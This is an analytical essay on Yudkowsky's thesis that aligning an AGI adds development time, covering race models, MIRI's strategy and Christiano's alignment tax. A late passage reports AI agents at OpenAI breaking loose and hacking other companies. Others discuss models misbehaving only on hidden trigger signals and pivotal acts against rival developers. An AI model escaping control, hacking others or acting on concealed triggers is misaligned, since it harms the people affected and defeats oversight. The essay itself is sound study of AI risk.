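# "Aligning an AGI adds significant development time": Yudkowsky's thesis and the dispute over the cost of safety

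## What does the thesis claim, and what are the arguments for it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most intellectual work at or above human level. Aligning an AGI means making it try to do what its developers or users intend. Researchers disagree about how much longer it takes to build an aligned AGI than an unaligned one. This matters because several groups may race to build the first AGI, and the group that takes more care may come second. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, an Arbital page dated 22 February 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the difference is large. His one-line summary of the reason is that alignment "foreseeably involves extra code and extra testing" and rules out doing everything the fastest way (Yudkowsky, 2017).

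Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He has grown more pessimistic since 2017, when he stated the thesis. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that in April 2022 he announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, and wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes a later book in which he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. The 2017 thesis is narrower and concerns how much longer a project with a fair chance of success would need.

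Arbital was a website whose makers hoped it would succeed Wikipedia. The project ended in 2017, and according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the team behind the LessWrong discussion forum later moved Arbital's public pages there with MIRI's help. Yudkowsky wrote this page for readers who accepted the orthogonality thesis, the claim that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, but doubted that alignment would add much development time. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* illustrates the claim with an alien who credibly offers humanity a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many paperclips, and a machine that simply wanted paperclips could use the same reasoning. On this view, making a machine more capable does not by itself give it good goals.

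### The proposition

Yudkowsky compares two "reasonably attainable" paths. On the first, a careful project builds "an aligned advanced AI", hurrying where it can but taking enough care to keep its probability of success above 25%. On the second, a corner-cutting project builds "an unaligned unlimited superintelligence", a system far beyond human ability with no restriction on what it does. If both projects have the same ideas about how to make AI capable, and similar computing power, Yudkowsky expects the careful project to need "at least 50% longer serial time" or two years longer, "whichever is less". Arbital invited its readers to vote on contested claims, which may explain the exact wording.

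Serial time is the calendar time needed for steps that must follow one another, so hiring more people does not shorten it. Soares gives a toy example in *A note about differential technological development*. Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that many people work on in parallel. The other 100 form four pieces that can also run at the same time, but each takes 25 years however many people join in. If AGI is 26 years away, the world has one year to spare, and anything that brings AGI two years closer is fatal, even if it completes all 900 of the parallel person-years.

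If the corner-cutting path takes T years, the thesis holds when the careful path takes at least T + min(T/2, 2) years.

| Corner-cutting path | 50% longer | Two years longer | Threshold for the careful path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 years | 3 years | 1.5 years |
| 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 3 years |
| 4 years | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |
| 10 years | 15 years | 12 years | 12 years |

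The two limits are equal for a four-year project. For longer projects, the required delay stays at two years, which adds 20% to a ten-year project and 10% to a twenty-year one. Yudkowsky's own wording in the closing lines of the page, "at least 50% more time", therefore overstates the claim for long projects. The threshold also depends on when the count starts, which the proposition doesn't specify. It is probably two years if the count starts when a laboratory is founded, but six months if it starts when the last capability idea is found and a year of work remains.

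The claim concerns the "default / ordinary / modal case", so a single careful project that finished quickly would not refute it. The careful project also doesn't have to be very safe. It needs only a 25% chance of success, and a developer who wanted better odds would presumably need even more time.

The careful project may stop at a limited system, while the corner-cutting project has to reach unlimited superintelligence. The limited system Yudkowsky has in mind is a "Task AGI", built to carry out bounded jobs. This fits a rule in Arbital's *Principles in AI alignment* that the first AGI should do what it must with the least amount of the least dangerous thinking. The thesis is therefore bolder than it first looks, because it says the careful project will finish later even though it may be building a less capable system.

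### Precedents from engineering

Yudkowsky's first argument takes what forecasters call the outside view: it sets aside the details of AI and looks at how similar projects have gone. He names six demands that can each, in his experience, add 50% to development time when a project takes them seriously:

- safety of any kind
- robust behaviour in new, one-shot situations that nobody can test in advance
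- robust behaviour under strong forces
- reliable avoidance of a single catastrophic failure
- resilience when strong optimisation pushes a system into unusual states
- conformance to complicated details of what a user wants

An aligned AGI would face most of these together. He thinks a project that met even two of them in less than 50% extra time would be extraordinarily lucky.

His examples come from many fields. Engineers check space probes extensively because they cannot repair them after launch. He writes that most of a rocket's cost goes into keeping it from exploding. NASA has produced almost bug-free code at 100 times the usual cost per line, with several reviews and layers of approval. OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, has less code than larger Linux projects, and he guesses that its developers take well over 50% more time to approve each element. An amateur puts far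 less effort into an encryption scheme than cryptographers put into trying to make sure a channel is secure. Surgeons work more slowly on people than they would on large plants if killing one in ten were acceptable. Hospital equipment needs extra testing, and a nuclear power plant that usually does not melt down is harder to build than a coal plant.

Yudkowsky cites no data for these examples, which he introduces as "obvious-seeming-to-me analogies". A larger weakness is that few of them measure development time. NASA's ratio is a cost per line, and a hundredfold cost could mean a hundred times as many staff working to the same launch date. His OpenBSD figure is labour per function. Rockets and reactors cost more than airplanes and coal plants, but they are different machines, so the comparison does not isolate the cost of safety. Only the surgeon and the space probe clearly involve a longer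 wait, because adding ten surgeons would not speed up an operation, and a final system test cannot begin until the system is built.

Yudkowsky explains why the extra labour should cause delay. Systems with demanding safety requirements need whole extra modules, properties that every part must respect, longer chains of approval, and deeper tests of both the parts and the whole. Their builders also can't use quick fixes that would be good enough if an explosion did not matter. Approvals and whole-system tests tend to happen in sequence, but one team can write extra modules while another trains the main system, so the modules add delay only if they are finished last. In a comment on Soares's note, one reader objected that engineering work has generally been easy to divide among many people, as wartime speed-ups show, and that theory is the exception. The reply was that alignment was not yet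 a well-specified engineering problem, but that many engineers could work on it in parallel once somebody worked out how to do it even in principle. If that is right, the delay depends on how much of the theory is finished before the race begins.

Later in 2017 Yudkowsky applied the same figure to secure software in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue between an investor called Amber and a security expert called Coral. Amber's company wants to build drones that trade goods in poor countries. Coral tells her to expect robust software to take two years longer or 50% longer, whichever is less, than a careless project with the same tools, insights, people and resources. She calls this a "very, very optimistic lower bound". Again, no measurements support the number. Coral's condition is stricter than Arbital's, which holds ideas and computing power equal but not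 staff. A careful AGI project with many more people could therefore satisfy Arbital's conditions and recover some of the delay.

Amber then asks whether good practice might make careful teams faster. Coral answers that anyone with the same tools can strip a fast careful method down into a faster careless one. The logic is sound, because a project free to use any method can use every method open to a careful project, so its shortest possible path cannot be longer. But this doesn't establish the size of the difference, which could be 50% or half a percent, and it compares only the best that each project could do. Real teams seldom find their shortest path, and careless ones may lose months to problems they created.

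Coral also mentions that OpenBSD "can't do a tenth of what Ubuntu does", Ubuntu being a popular version of Linux, because its reviewers cannot check that much code. OpenBSD's developers achieved security mostly by leaving out features. A careful AGI project could likewise build a narrower system and finish at about the same time as its rival, but its system would be less powerful.

### A list of delays

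In the second argument, Yudkowsky takes the inside view and considers what a careful team would spend its extra time on. He starts with Roman bridges, some of which have stood for two thousand years, far longer than anyone needed, because their builders did not understand them well enough to make them just strong enough. An AGI team in a hurry will also lack that understanding. It cannot know in advance which part will nearly fail, so it has to over-engineer everything. His example is the O-rings, the rubber seals that failed on the Space Shuttle. Builders who do not know beforehand that the seals are the weak point cannot strengthen only the seals.

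Some of the extra time on his list goes into building tools that make the system's thinking visible, and perhaps a second AI, trained on different data, to inspect the first. The team cannot put a huge neural network wherever one would be convenient, because people must be able to understand what some components do. It cannot rent servers from Amazon, because it does not trust the company with its code or the internet with its AI. It must also rework every new optimisation method to keep the system within its bounds, and then, in his words, "everyone has to stare at it".

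Other items slow the work itself. A corner-cutting team can let the AGI improve itself and gain new abilities that way. The careful team allows this only on small parts that it does not vitally need to understand, and has to build the remaining abilities by hand. If a person must approve every major action, the system can act only as fast as people can approve. Before deployment, the programmers talk with the AI at length about what it expects to happen, while colleagues slow it down to read its internal thoughts. When something strange occurs, the careful team stops to find the cause, while its rival would try patches until the program ran again. These items support the claim about serial time much better than the engineering analogies do, because adding another hundred employees would do little to shorten most of them.

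Soares wrote a longer list in July 2017, later published as *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. He imagined a company, DeepAI, that could have its system improving itself within a year if it ignored the consequences. He then listed discoveries that might force the company to redesign or retrain large parts of the system. The programmers want an alarm that sounds when the system thinks in forbidden ways, but its thoughts are scattered over many components and no tool can classify them. When they forbid it to think about deceiving people, it can no longer ask them clarifying questions. They want it to ask questions in terms humans can follow, and building the translation takes months. If the corner-cutting path takes a year, the Arbital threshold is six months of added time, which one or two such redesigns would reach.

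Soares warned that the list was narrow and that he expected the real trouble to come earlier, when developers would see signs of dangerous thoughts inside a mass of numbers and not know how to change them. He also gave a reason to expect retrofits to be slow. Adding a feature to Twitter is far harder than adding it to a bare copy written in an afternoon, because the feature must not break anything else in the larger system.

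Neither list gives measured durations for its entries, and both describe systems that nobody had built. Some entries may never apply. Yudkowsky replies that his conclusion does not depend on his particular items, because anyone with a concrete plan for alignment will have some list of time-consuming precautions, and one important idea will turn out to need several times the expected work. This reasonably answers a critic who disputes a single entry, but it does not establish the 50% figure, because the total depends on how many of the precautions delay the main work and for how long.

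### Optimism in planning

Yudkowsky's third argument is that people who disagree may be making an ordinary planning error. He thinks that even someone who expects a software project to go well should allow for unforeseen problems, and should not make critics prove each delay in advance. He asks whether a project manager would believe that building a critical feature into every part of a program, to a high standard, could add only 10% to development time. He also recalls an "old experiment" in which students' best-case and average-case forecasts were the same, and actual results were usually slightly worse than their worst-case forecasts.

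That memory seems to combine two experiments. In an earlier essay, *Planning Fallacy*, Yudkowsky credits the first half to Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*. They asked 81 undergraduates to choose an assignment due within three weeks and write a best-case, worst-case or realistic account of how they would finish it. Each student then said when the work would be done if events went that way. On average, the best-case group gave a time 2.37 days before the deadline, the realistic group 1.43 days before it, and the worst-case group 0.74 days after it. The first two figures did not differ significantly, though with fewer than thirty students in a group, the study could have missed a real difference.

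The students' final predictions averaged 1.35 days before the deadline, but they finished almost exactly on it. Although none expected to be late, 20% were. The worst-case forecasts, however, were too pessimistic. The students who made them finished slightly before their deadline, significantly earlier than those forecasts had implied.

*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) fits the second half of the memory. The researchers telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis. On average, the students' best guess was 33.9 days, and they predicted 27.4 days if everything went as well as possible and 48.6 if everything went as badly as possible. Those who finished took 55.5 days on average. This was about a week longer than the worst-case estimate, but the difference was not statistically significant, and nearly half the students (48.7%) met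 their worst-case date. "Usually slightly worse" is therefore barely true of this study and false of the other.

Both papers nonetheless provide good evidence that people are optimistic about their own deadlines. The students took 64% longer to finish their theses than their best guess. It is harder to get from there to Yudkowsky's thesis, because the planners of a corner-cutting project can be just as optimistic. If both projects overrun by the same proportion, the ratio between them stays the same. Suppose precautions add 10% to a four-year project. If both versions overran by 64%, the gap would grow from about five months to about eight, but the careful version would still take 10% longer. Optimism changes the ratio only if it affects the safety work more than everything else. For a forecast of 10% to become 50%, the precautions would have to take five times as long as planned while the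 rest of the project kept to schedule. Yudkowsky has some ground for expecting an imbalance, since the safety work is the part that must succeed the first time under conditions nobody can fully test, but evidence from students' coursework cannot show how large it would be.

Both research groups also found that the bias depends on whose work people are predicting. Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when other people would finish, and the observers overestimated how long the work would take. Newby-Clark and colleagues found that people who ignored pessimistic scenarios for themselves considered them for others. Yudkowsky's doubters were mostly judging someone else's future project. The psychology he appeals to therefore gives good reason to distrust an AI company's own safety schedule, but much less reason to think that outside sceptics are too hopeful.

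### What the argument takes for granted

Yudkowsky's argument assumes the reader already grants that alignment is "not completely trivial". Orthogonality, the claim that a capable system could have almost any goal, does not establish this by itself, because it leaves open how hard it is for developers to give a system the goal they want. Yudkowsky also needs a premise about how difficult good goals are to specify. According to Arbital's *Understandability principle*, only people who reject either orthogonality or the "Fragility of Cosmopolitan Value" deny the importance of deliberate work on alignment. The second is roughly the claim that a future shaped by carelessly chosen goals would contain little of worth even by broad-minded standards. Yudkowsky accepts that many of the burdensome precautions would be unnecessary if his premises were false. To readers who think alignment is easy, he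 answers that an easy property can still take 50% longer in practice when new software has to get it right on its first run.

The other assumption is that the rival cuts every corner. But a company that sells AI needs a product that follows instructions, so it has to do whatever alignment work its customers would notice was missing. The rocket analogy supports this objection, since every launch company pays to keep its rockets from exploding. In the dialogue, Amber asks whether careless engineers would fail to produce working software at all. Coral replies that careless teams routinely fix the bugs that show up in ordinary testing and ship the product with the holes that appear only under attack. By analogy, a corner-cutting AGI project would teach its system to behave well in daily use and ignore how it might behave once it was powerful enough to resist correction.

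The reply leaves the thesis intact as Yudkowsky worded it, but makes it less useful as a forecast. Work that both projects must do doesn't add to the difference in their development times. Outside pressure may also slow the careless project. *Want to win the AGI race?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a company's board and the American national security establishment would intervene if many experts publicly warned that a model could start hurting people, though it concedes that society might respond as clumsily as it did to covid. The careful project would then be delayed only by precautions that neither customers nor governments would have forced on both projects, and Yudkowsky doesn't estimate that delay separately.

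## What would the extra time mean for a race between projects?

The extra time matters in a race only if it is longer than the leader's head start. Suppose a project that cuts every corner takes T years, and safety adds X. A careful leader finishes T + X years after it starts. A rival that cuts every corner and starts L years later finishes T + L years after the leader's start, so the leader finishes first only if L is greater than X.

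Suppose a leading project could finish in three years by cutting corners, and that doing the work safely would add a year and a half, the smallest delay that would satisfy Yudkowsky's thesis for a project of that length. If the leader works safely, it finishes after four and a half years. A rival six months behind that cuts corners finishes after three and a half, a year before the leader.

With a lead of more than eighteen months, the careful project would win with no other change. Alignment research done in advance could also shorten the delay, but it would have to remove more than twelve of the eighteen months. A more limited system might be quicker to build, unless the eighteen-month delay is already for such a system, as Yudkowsky's comparison allows. Governments could slow the rival by more than a year, or the two projects could agree not to race. Smaller changes could also be enough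 in combination. If the leader gains four months, finishes five months of the safety work beforehand and its rival loses four months, its lead grows from six months to fourteen, its delay falls from eighteen months to thirteen, and it wins by a month.

Finishing first does not guarantee a good outcome. The careful project may still fail, and the rival will carry on unless something stops it. In this example, a careful project with a two-year lead would finish six months before its rival, and would have to use that time to keep the rival's system from causing the disaster that its own system avoided.

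### MIRI's plan and why it changed

The same comparison appears in the strategy that MIRI (2017) published that December. MIRI reasoned backwards from a good long-run future, asking at each step how humanity would most likely get there. People would need a stable period in which to make good decisions. Before that, somebody would have to end the "acute risk period", in which AGI could cause a catastrophe. MIRI expected this to require a new technology, which a limited AGI would help develop by automating a small set of science and engineering tasks. It called this system a "minimal aligned AGI", meaning one that was aligned and had no more ability than the job required.

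The project that built the AGI would need a lead long enough to spend substantial time on safety. It would also need tight security, secrecy about its research, trustworthy leaders, ample resources and a commitment to the common good. MIRI believed that no existing project met all these conditions.

Even a good project with a long lead could fail if it chose the wrong kind of AGI. MIRI did not expect developers to be able to align most kinds after the fact "without long, multi-year delays". It wanted leading researchers to favour designs that people could understand from the start, and to accept only changes that kept them understandable. MIRI aimed its own research at this step, trying to shorten the eighteen months in the example while leaving the lead to whichever responsible developer was ahead.

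Two months later, in a podcast interview that MIRI transcribed as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI* (2018), Yudkowsky called the arms race the "little big problem". For example, China might act responsibly, but Russia might then copy its code and take off the safeties. He thought the bigger problem was that nobody knew how to build a "nice AI" at all. Until somebody did, there would be no careful project that a lead could help.

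By September 2021 Yudkowsky was more pessimistic. He told a group of researchers that if AGI arrived in anything like the current world, he would expect DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to build it first. He expected another developer to follow in about a year, unless somebody stole the code sooner, and the technology to reach less careful companies, intelligence agencies and hobbyists within a few years. The first developer's lead might last three months or two years. Yudkowsky thought it would be too hard to align a system powerful enough to stop the next group in that time. Even in plausible best cases, he knew of no way to hold back the next competitor for more than a couple of years.

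He did think that developers could stop giving away their leads. Researchers earn status by announcing a result, then publishing the paper, the code, and finally the trained model, and each step helps others catch up. A company that became secretive only in the last months before AGI would already have published most of what its rivals needed, so they might need only three more months to catch up.

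In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that the time to solve alignment is limited. He expected five other developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the leader gaining that ability. If the most powerful developers held back, they would delay the deadline but not remove it, because better hardware and software would let weaker groups build the same thing. Nor would it be enough for the leader to build something weak and safe, since a less careful company might build something stronger six months later. The leader would have to align a system capable of a "pivotal act", an action that prevents everyone else from building an unaligned AGI. His usual example was destroying all the GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He said he did not advocate this and used it only to indicate how powerful the system would have to be.

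The extra time had also become harder to estimate. Yudkowsky wrote in the same essay that, with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. On that view, most of the delay comes from not knowing what works. Two years is then only a minimum, and the actual delay depends on how long it takes to find out. By 2022 he no longer expected anyone to do so in time.

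MIRI had once hoped that a good project would win the race, but in 2023 it put policy and public communication ahead of research and sought an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. Its leaders had already judged that the research push they began in 2017 had largely failed, and they had less hope of a technical solution. The public and politicians had also proved more receptive to their warnings than they expected. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI wrote that building such AI this decade would bring "an unprecedented catastrophe". In November 2025 its governance team published a draft scheme, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), under which states would halt dangerous advances until development can proceed without risking extinction, geopolitical instability or misuse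 by malicious actors.

### Building a lead and spending it on safety

A developer who rejects MIRI's conclusion can keep the older plan of getting ahead and then using the lead for safety work. Rose (2019), in *Confused about AI research as a means of addressing AI risk*, asked why this should work, since a company that built a much safer car would achieve little if nobody bought it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, replied that if the leaders in the field were willing to invest in safety, the world could survive a degree of non-competitiveness "in line with the size of their lead". He added that the real situation was messier. In his version, several leaders could all accept a handicap as long as those behind them stayed behind.

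OpenAI's charter, which another participant quoted in the same discussion, contains a promise that could lengthen the lead. If a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the worked example, if a rival six months behind joined the leader, the lead would become the distance to the third project. The promise is less reassuring because OpenAI itself would decide whether its competitor was careful enough and close enough to deserve help.

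In late 2026 the argument turned to whether safety-minded developers should be in the race at all. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, defends people who want developers to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Alexander, a fellow blogger, supports campaigning for a global pause but objects to making unilateral stopping the main or only demand. Mowshowitz answers that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He thinks, though, that he and Alexander differ less in practice than it appears.

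The usual reason for continuing is that a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. In the worked example, the rival finishes after three and a half years whether the leader stops or proceeds carefully, so continuing does not prevent the bad outcome. Continuing would help if the lead were longer than the delay and the leader used it to slow down. A company that never slows down, for fear of losing its lead, gets no safety from that lead and may help its rivals by showing them what works.

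### A model of the choice between speed and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how much safety competing teams would choose. Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

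When μ is large, differences in ability mostly decide the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. Skimping can easily decide the race if μ is small, which is the case that fits Yudkowsky's thesis, since the thesis implies that skimping saves a great deal of time.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 it doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of safety levels at which no team could do better by changing only its own.

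Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning gives it s and losing gives it s(1 − e), so the expected gain is seε/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut raises the chance of disaster by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain equals the loss at s = μ/(en), so teams choose that level, or complete safety if that figure is 1 or more.

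If everyone's capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e, and this is the leader's safety level. At maximum enmity (e = 1), the leader can give up exactly its lead for safety, which is the condition from the start of this section. At half that enmity, it can give up twice its lead, because the runner-up would rather lose to a fairly careful team than win with a dangerous system.

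In the third case each team knows only its own capability x and chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risks. Setting μ = 1 in the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
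| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams reduces the danger in every case, and more teams usually increase it. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because a larger field then makes a weak team less likely to win by taking risks. The danger is greater when teams know each other's capabilities than when they know nothing about capabilities, since a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to skimp on safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams and merging them. They also suggest secrecy in some circumstances, but warn that it can interfere with trust.

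The percentages are not forecasts, because the teams in the model choose their safety level once, are equally hostile to one another and know exactly how much risk each precaution removes. The formula for public information is still useful today. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were effectively ignorant of their own ability to build AI. Companies that now publish test results and sell models their competitors can try are closer to the public case, in which a narrow lead allows few precautions.

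### When a shared disaster does not deter anyone

A newer model, in Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), gives a more pessimistic result. Two players each decide when to deploy an AGI. The first to succeed gains nearly everything and the second roughly nothing, but if the AGI is misaligned, both suffer a catastrophic loss, D. Because D enters both players' payoffs in the same way, it cancels out of the equation that determines when they deploy. Raising D therefore does not make them wait, and rational players end up deploying in more situations where the expected result is negative. Tan calls these situations the "suicide region", and argues that smaller disasters would not end the race either, because the prize for winning would remain.

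A disaster also hurts everyone in the 2013 model, but the prospect of one restrains the teams because a team that cuts its own safety makes disaster more likely. In Tan's model, D cancels only because the second player faces the same chance of ruin whatever it does. If waiting would let a careful leader finish with a safer system, the rival would gain something by waiting, and D should no longer cancel. Tan's result therefore applies to a race in which nobody trusts the leader to be careful. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the cost of misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first.

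Tan proposes two remedies, neither of which requires a careful project to be ahead. The first is legal liability, which eliminates the suicide region if it reaches 2D, the combined harm to both players. Tan acknowledges that liability would have to work as a threat, since no court could collect damages after human extinction. The second remedy is to share the winner's gains with the loser, which would reduce the reward for deploying first.

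### How much breathing room do leaders have?

In 2018 Christiano gave a reason to doubt that any developer would have a long lead. He thought early developers would probably work alongside AI "that's almost as good", and that they "really won't have that much breathing room". For example, a new human-level AI could not take over every vulnerable computer, because weaker AIs would already have taken over the easy ones. He found it conceivable, but much less likely, that an early developer could take its time and still reshape the world.

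If he is right, the plan to build a lead is weaker, because the leader has less time for safety and finishing first gives it less power to stop everyone else. A careful project that comes second may also lose less, as long as the winner's system hasn't already caused a catastrophe. Christiano said that competitive pressure was in some sense the only reason there was a problem, though he guessed that perhaps a third of the problem would remain without competition, because people would still want the benefits of AI quickly.

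A project's lead, measured in time, may also shrink as AI improves. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, an essay on whether gradual progress could still give one project a "decisive strategic advantage", considers a leader that makes only 10% of its discoveries itself and takes the rest from public research. Faster public research would speed up its rival too, so the leader would get slightly further ahead in progress while its lead in time shrank sharply. A gap that takes a year to cover at today's pace would take three months if general progress became four times as fast. Safety work might speed up as well, but the parts that require people to inspect results and approve actions would probably speed up less.

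Events in 2026 suggest that the leading American companies are close together. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount that by March Anthropic had found nation-state-level hacking ability in its Mythos model. In July, AI agents that had broken loose at OpenAI began hacking other companies. The four months between these events are a rough estimate of the gap, since OpenAI's systems may have had the ability earlier. A four-month lead would cover the delay in Yudkowsky's thesis only if the corner-cutting path took less than eight months.

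The leaders' advantage over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, depends on what the leaders have kept private. Comparisons of released models can understate that advantage if a company has a stronger unreleased system. A leader loses its advantage in a model as soon as it publishes the weights, and can also lose it if someone steals them.

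## How did Christiano turn the delay into a tax?

A leader who is only a few months ahead can still be careful if the safety work takes less time than that. Paul Christiano took up this side of the problem in a 2019 talk at the EA Global conference in San Francisco, later published as *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020), where he discussed how to reduce an "alignment tax". The tax is the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", or the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and one that is as competent as possible. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry treats the talk as the first recorded use of the term and notes that Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky.

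Yudkowsky had put a minimum on the delay, measured in serial time. Christiano described his tax as a loss of ability rather than time, and he put no number on it. Later writers widened the idea. LessWrong's reference page *Alignment tax*, for example, includes developer time, computing power and performance.

Christiano also used "alignment" more narrowly, to mean only that an AI is trying to do what people want, and treated its competence at doing so as a separate matter. In a comment on *AI alignment landscape* (2019), Christiano's post about the talk, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah noted that the tax applied to alignment but not to competence. Shah thought that a well-motivated AI would hopefully check with people before doing anything unusual and irreversible, which would make its general reliability less important. Yudkowsky's engineering list, by contrast, includes robust behaviour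 in every kind of new situation. Christiano's tax could therefore be smaller than Yudkowsky's delay for the same project simply because it covers less work.

### Paying the tax or reducing it

LessWrong's page describes two extremes. If alignment doesn't reduce performance at all, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. If it eliminates all performance, developers must choose between an unaligned AI and no AI. In the race from the previous section, any lead would be long enough in the first case, but only an agreement not to build would help in the second. According to the page, the tax is probably somewhere in between. It can be prohibitive well below 100%, though, because it only has to be larger than developers are willing or able to bear.

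Christiano therefore saw two ways to respond, which EA Forum's *Alignment tax* summarises. One is to get developers to pay the tax, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce the tax through research. Shah classed the first as strategy and policy work, and noted that better coordination often also helps people handle the wider impacts of AI.

Researchers can reduce the tax by advancing the kinds of AI that are easiest to align. In his talk, Christiano imagined a choice between systems whose beliefs and reasoning people can interpret and opaque systems that developers optimise until they work. Someone who thinks the interpretable kind is easier to align can lower the tax by making that kind more capable. Christiano attributed this outlook to MIRI, whose 2017 strategy did favour designs that people could understand from the start. The drawback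 is that the favoured kind of AI has to catch up with whatever everyone else is using.

Christiano mostly worked on the alternative, which is to find versions of developers' existing algorithms that can be aligned. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an August 2019 interview, he discussed his own proposal, iterated amplification. An overseer puts in a lot of effort to get slightly better performance than the current AI can give alone. Training then "distils" the result into a system that needs fewer resources, and the cycle repeats. If this worked, developers could keep the power of machine learning, and the oversight would be the only added burden. He doubted that the final algorithm would look much like anything he could write down at the time.

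If the delay is a tax that research can reduce, people outside the race can help years in advance, and anything they publish reduces it for every developer, including those who would otherwise have skipped alignment. But a tax may also recur. A two-year delay happens once, whereas an aligned system that costs 10% more to run adds that expense for as long as it is in use.

### The disagreement over its size

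None of this shows that the tax is small. In the AI Impacts interview, Christiano summarised part of MIRI's case as "doing things right generally seems a lot harder than doing them". He went on to say that once theory has shown that alignment is even a little hard, a giant organisation has to achieve it amid the usual chaos, and that the harder goal brings extra steps. This is essentially Yudkowsky's argument from engineering.

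Christiano gave at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve the problem on paper in advance, with "no additional engineering effort required". He guessed that MIRI would put the chance above zero, but low. He warned that all his numbers were "very made up". Even at face value, this estimate is compatible with the Arbital thesis, because Yudkowsky's claim concerns the typical case and a one-in-three chance of no delay leaves a two-in-three chance of some. Christiano also put the odds that alignment was a non-trivial problem at only two to one, but Yudkowsky was addressing readers who already accepted that it was.

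Christiano's optimism comes largely from his experience with algorithms. He thinks that problems of this kind are usually either impossible or fairly easy. Many of the solvable ones take a year of effort, and many of the rest take ten or a hundred. In his view, clean problems that are solvable but need a huge effort are rare. He conceded that messier problems are more likely to need a great deal of work, and alignment may well be messy. Ten years is also quick for a hard research problem, but far longer than any lead that Yudkowsky or Christiano expected a developer to have. So his argument supports a low tax only if most of the research is finished before the race becomes close.

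MIRI's researchers relied partly on a belief that proposed solutions only moved the core difficulty around. Christiano replied that hardly any candidate solutions had been tried and had failed, and that a few unsuccessful attempts are weak evidence of how hard a problem is. They disagreed, for example, about adversarial training, in which testers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it not to. A model might misbehave only when it sees a signal that it can easily recognise but testers cannot produce. Christiano thought that formal verification, or tools for seeing what a model's decisions depend on, might plausibly fix this weakness. MIRI's researchers thought such methods missed the essence of the problem. Christiano had the stronger argument here, since they could not point to a record of failures, but calling a solution plausible does not establish a one-in-three chance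 of complete success. The engineering half of MIRI's case makes some delay likely even if the theory is easy.

The lack of clear evidence also made Christiano more hopeful that developers would accept the delay. Bergal (2019) wrote in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, AI Impacts' summary of the interview, that people who aren't worried now may become worried as AI approaches human level. If alignment proves hard, Christiano expects researchers to learn why from their failed attempts, and a convincing explanation would give developers a reason to hold back. MIRI believed that the difficulty was already visible and had not persuaded most people.

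Part of the dispute is about what alignment work has to achieve. Christiano wanted to leave the next generation of AIs in about as good a position as people were in when they built them, and to let those smarter AIs work out how to align their successors. MIRI counted aligning the successors as part of the job. Christiano also insisted that an aligned system be competitive, meaning that it should do its work about as well as an unaligned one could. The interviewers mentioned a goal they had heard from people at MIRI, an AGI that can copy a strawberry without disrupting anything else too badly. Christiano thought an aligned AI should certainly manage this, but the example made competitiveness easy to overlook. He guessed that MIRI was "more willing to settle for an AI that does one thing", partly because it was more pessimistic.

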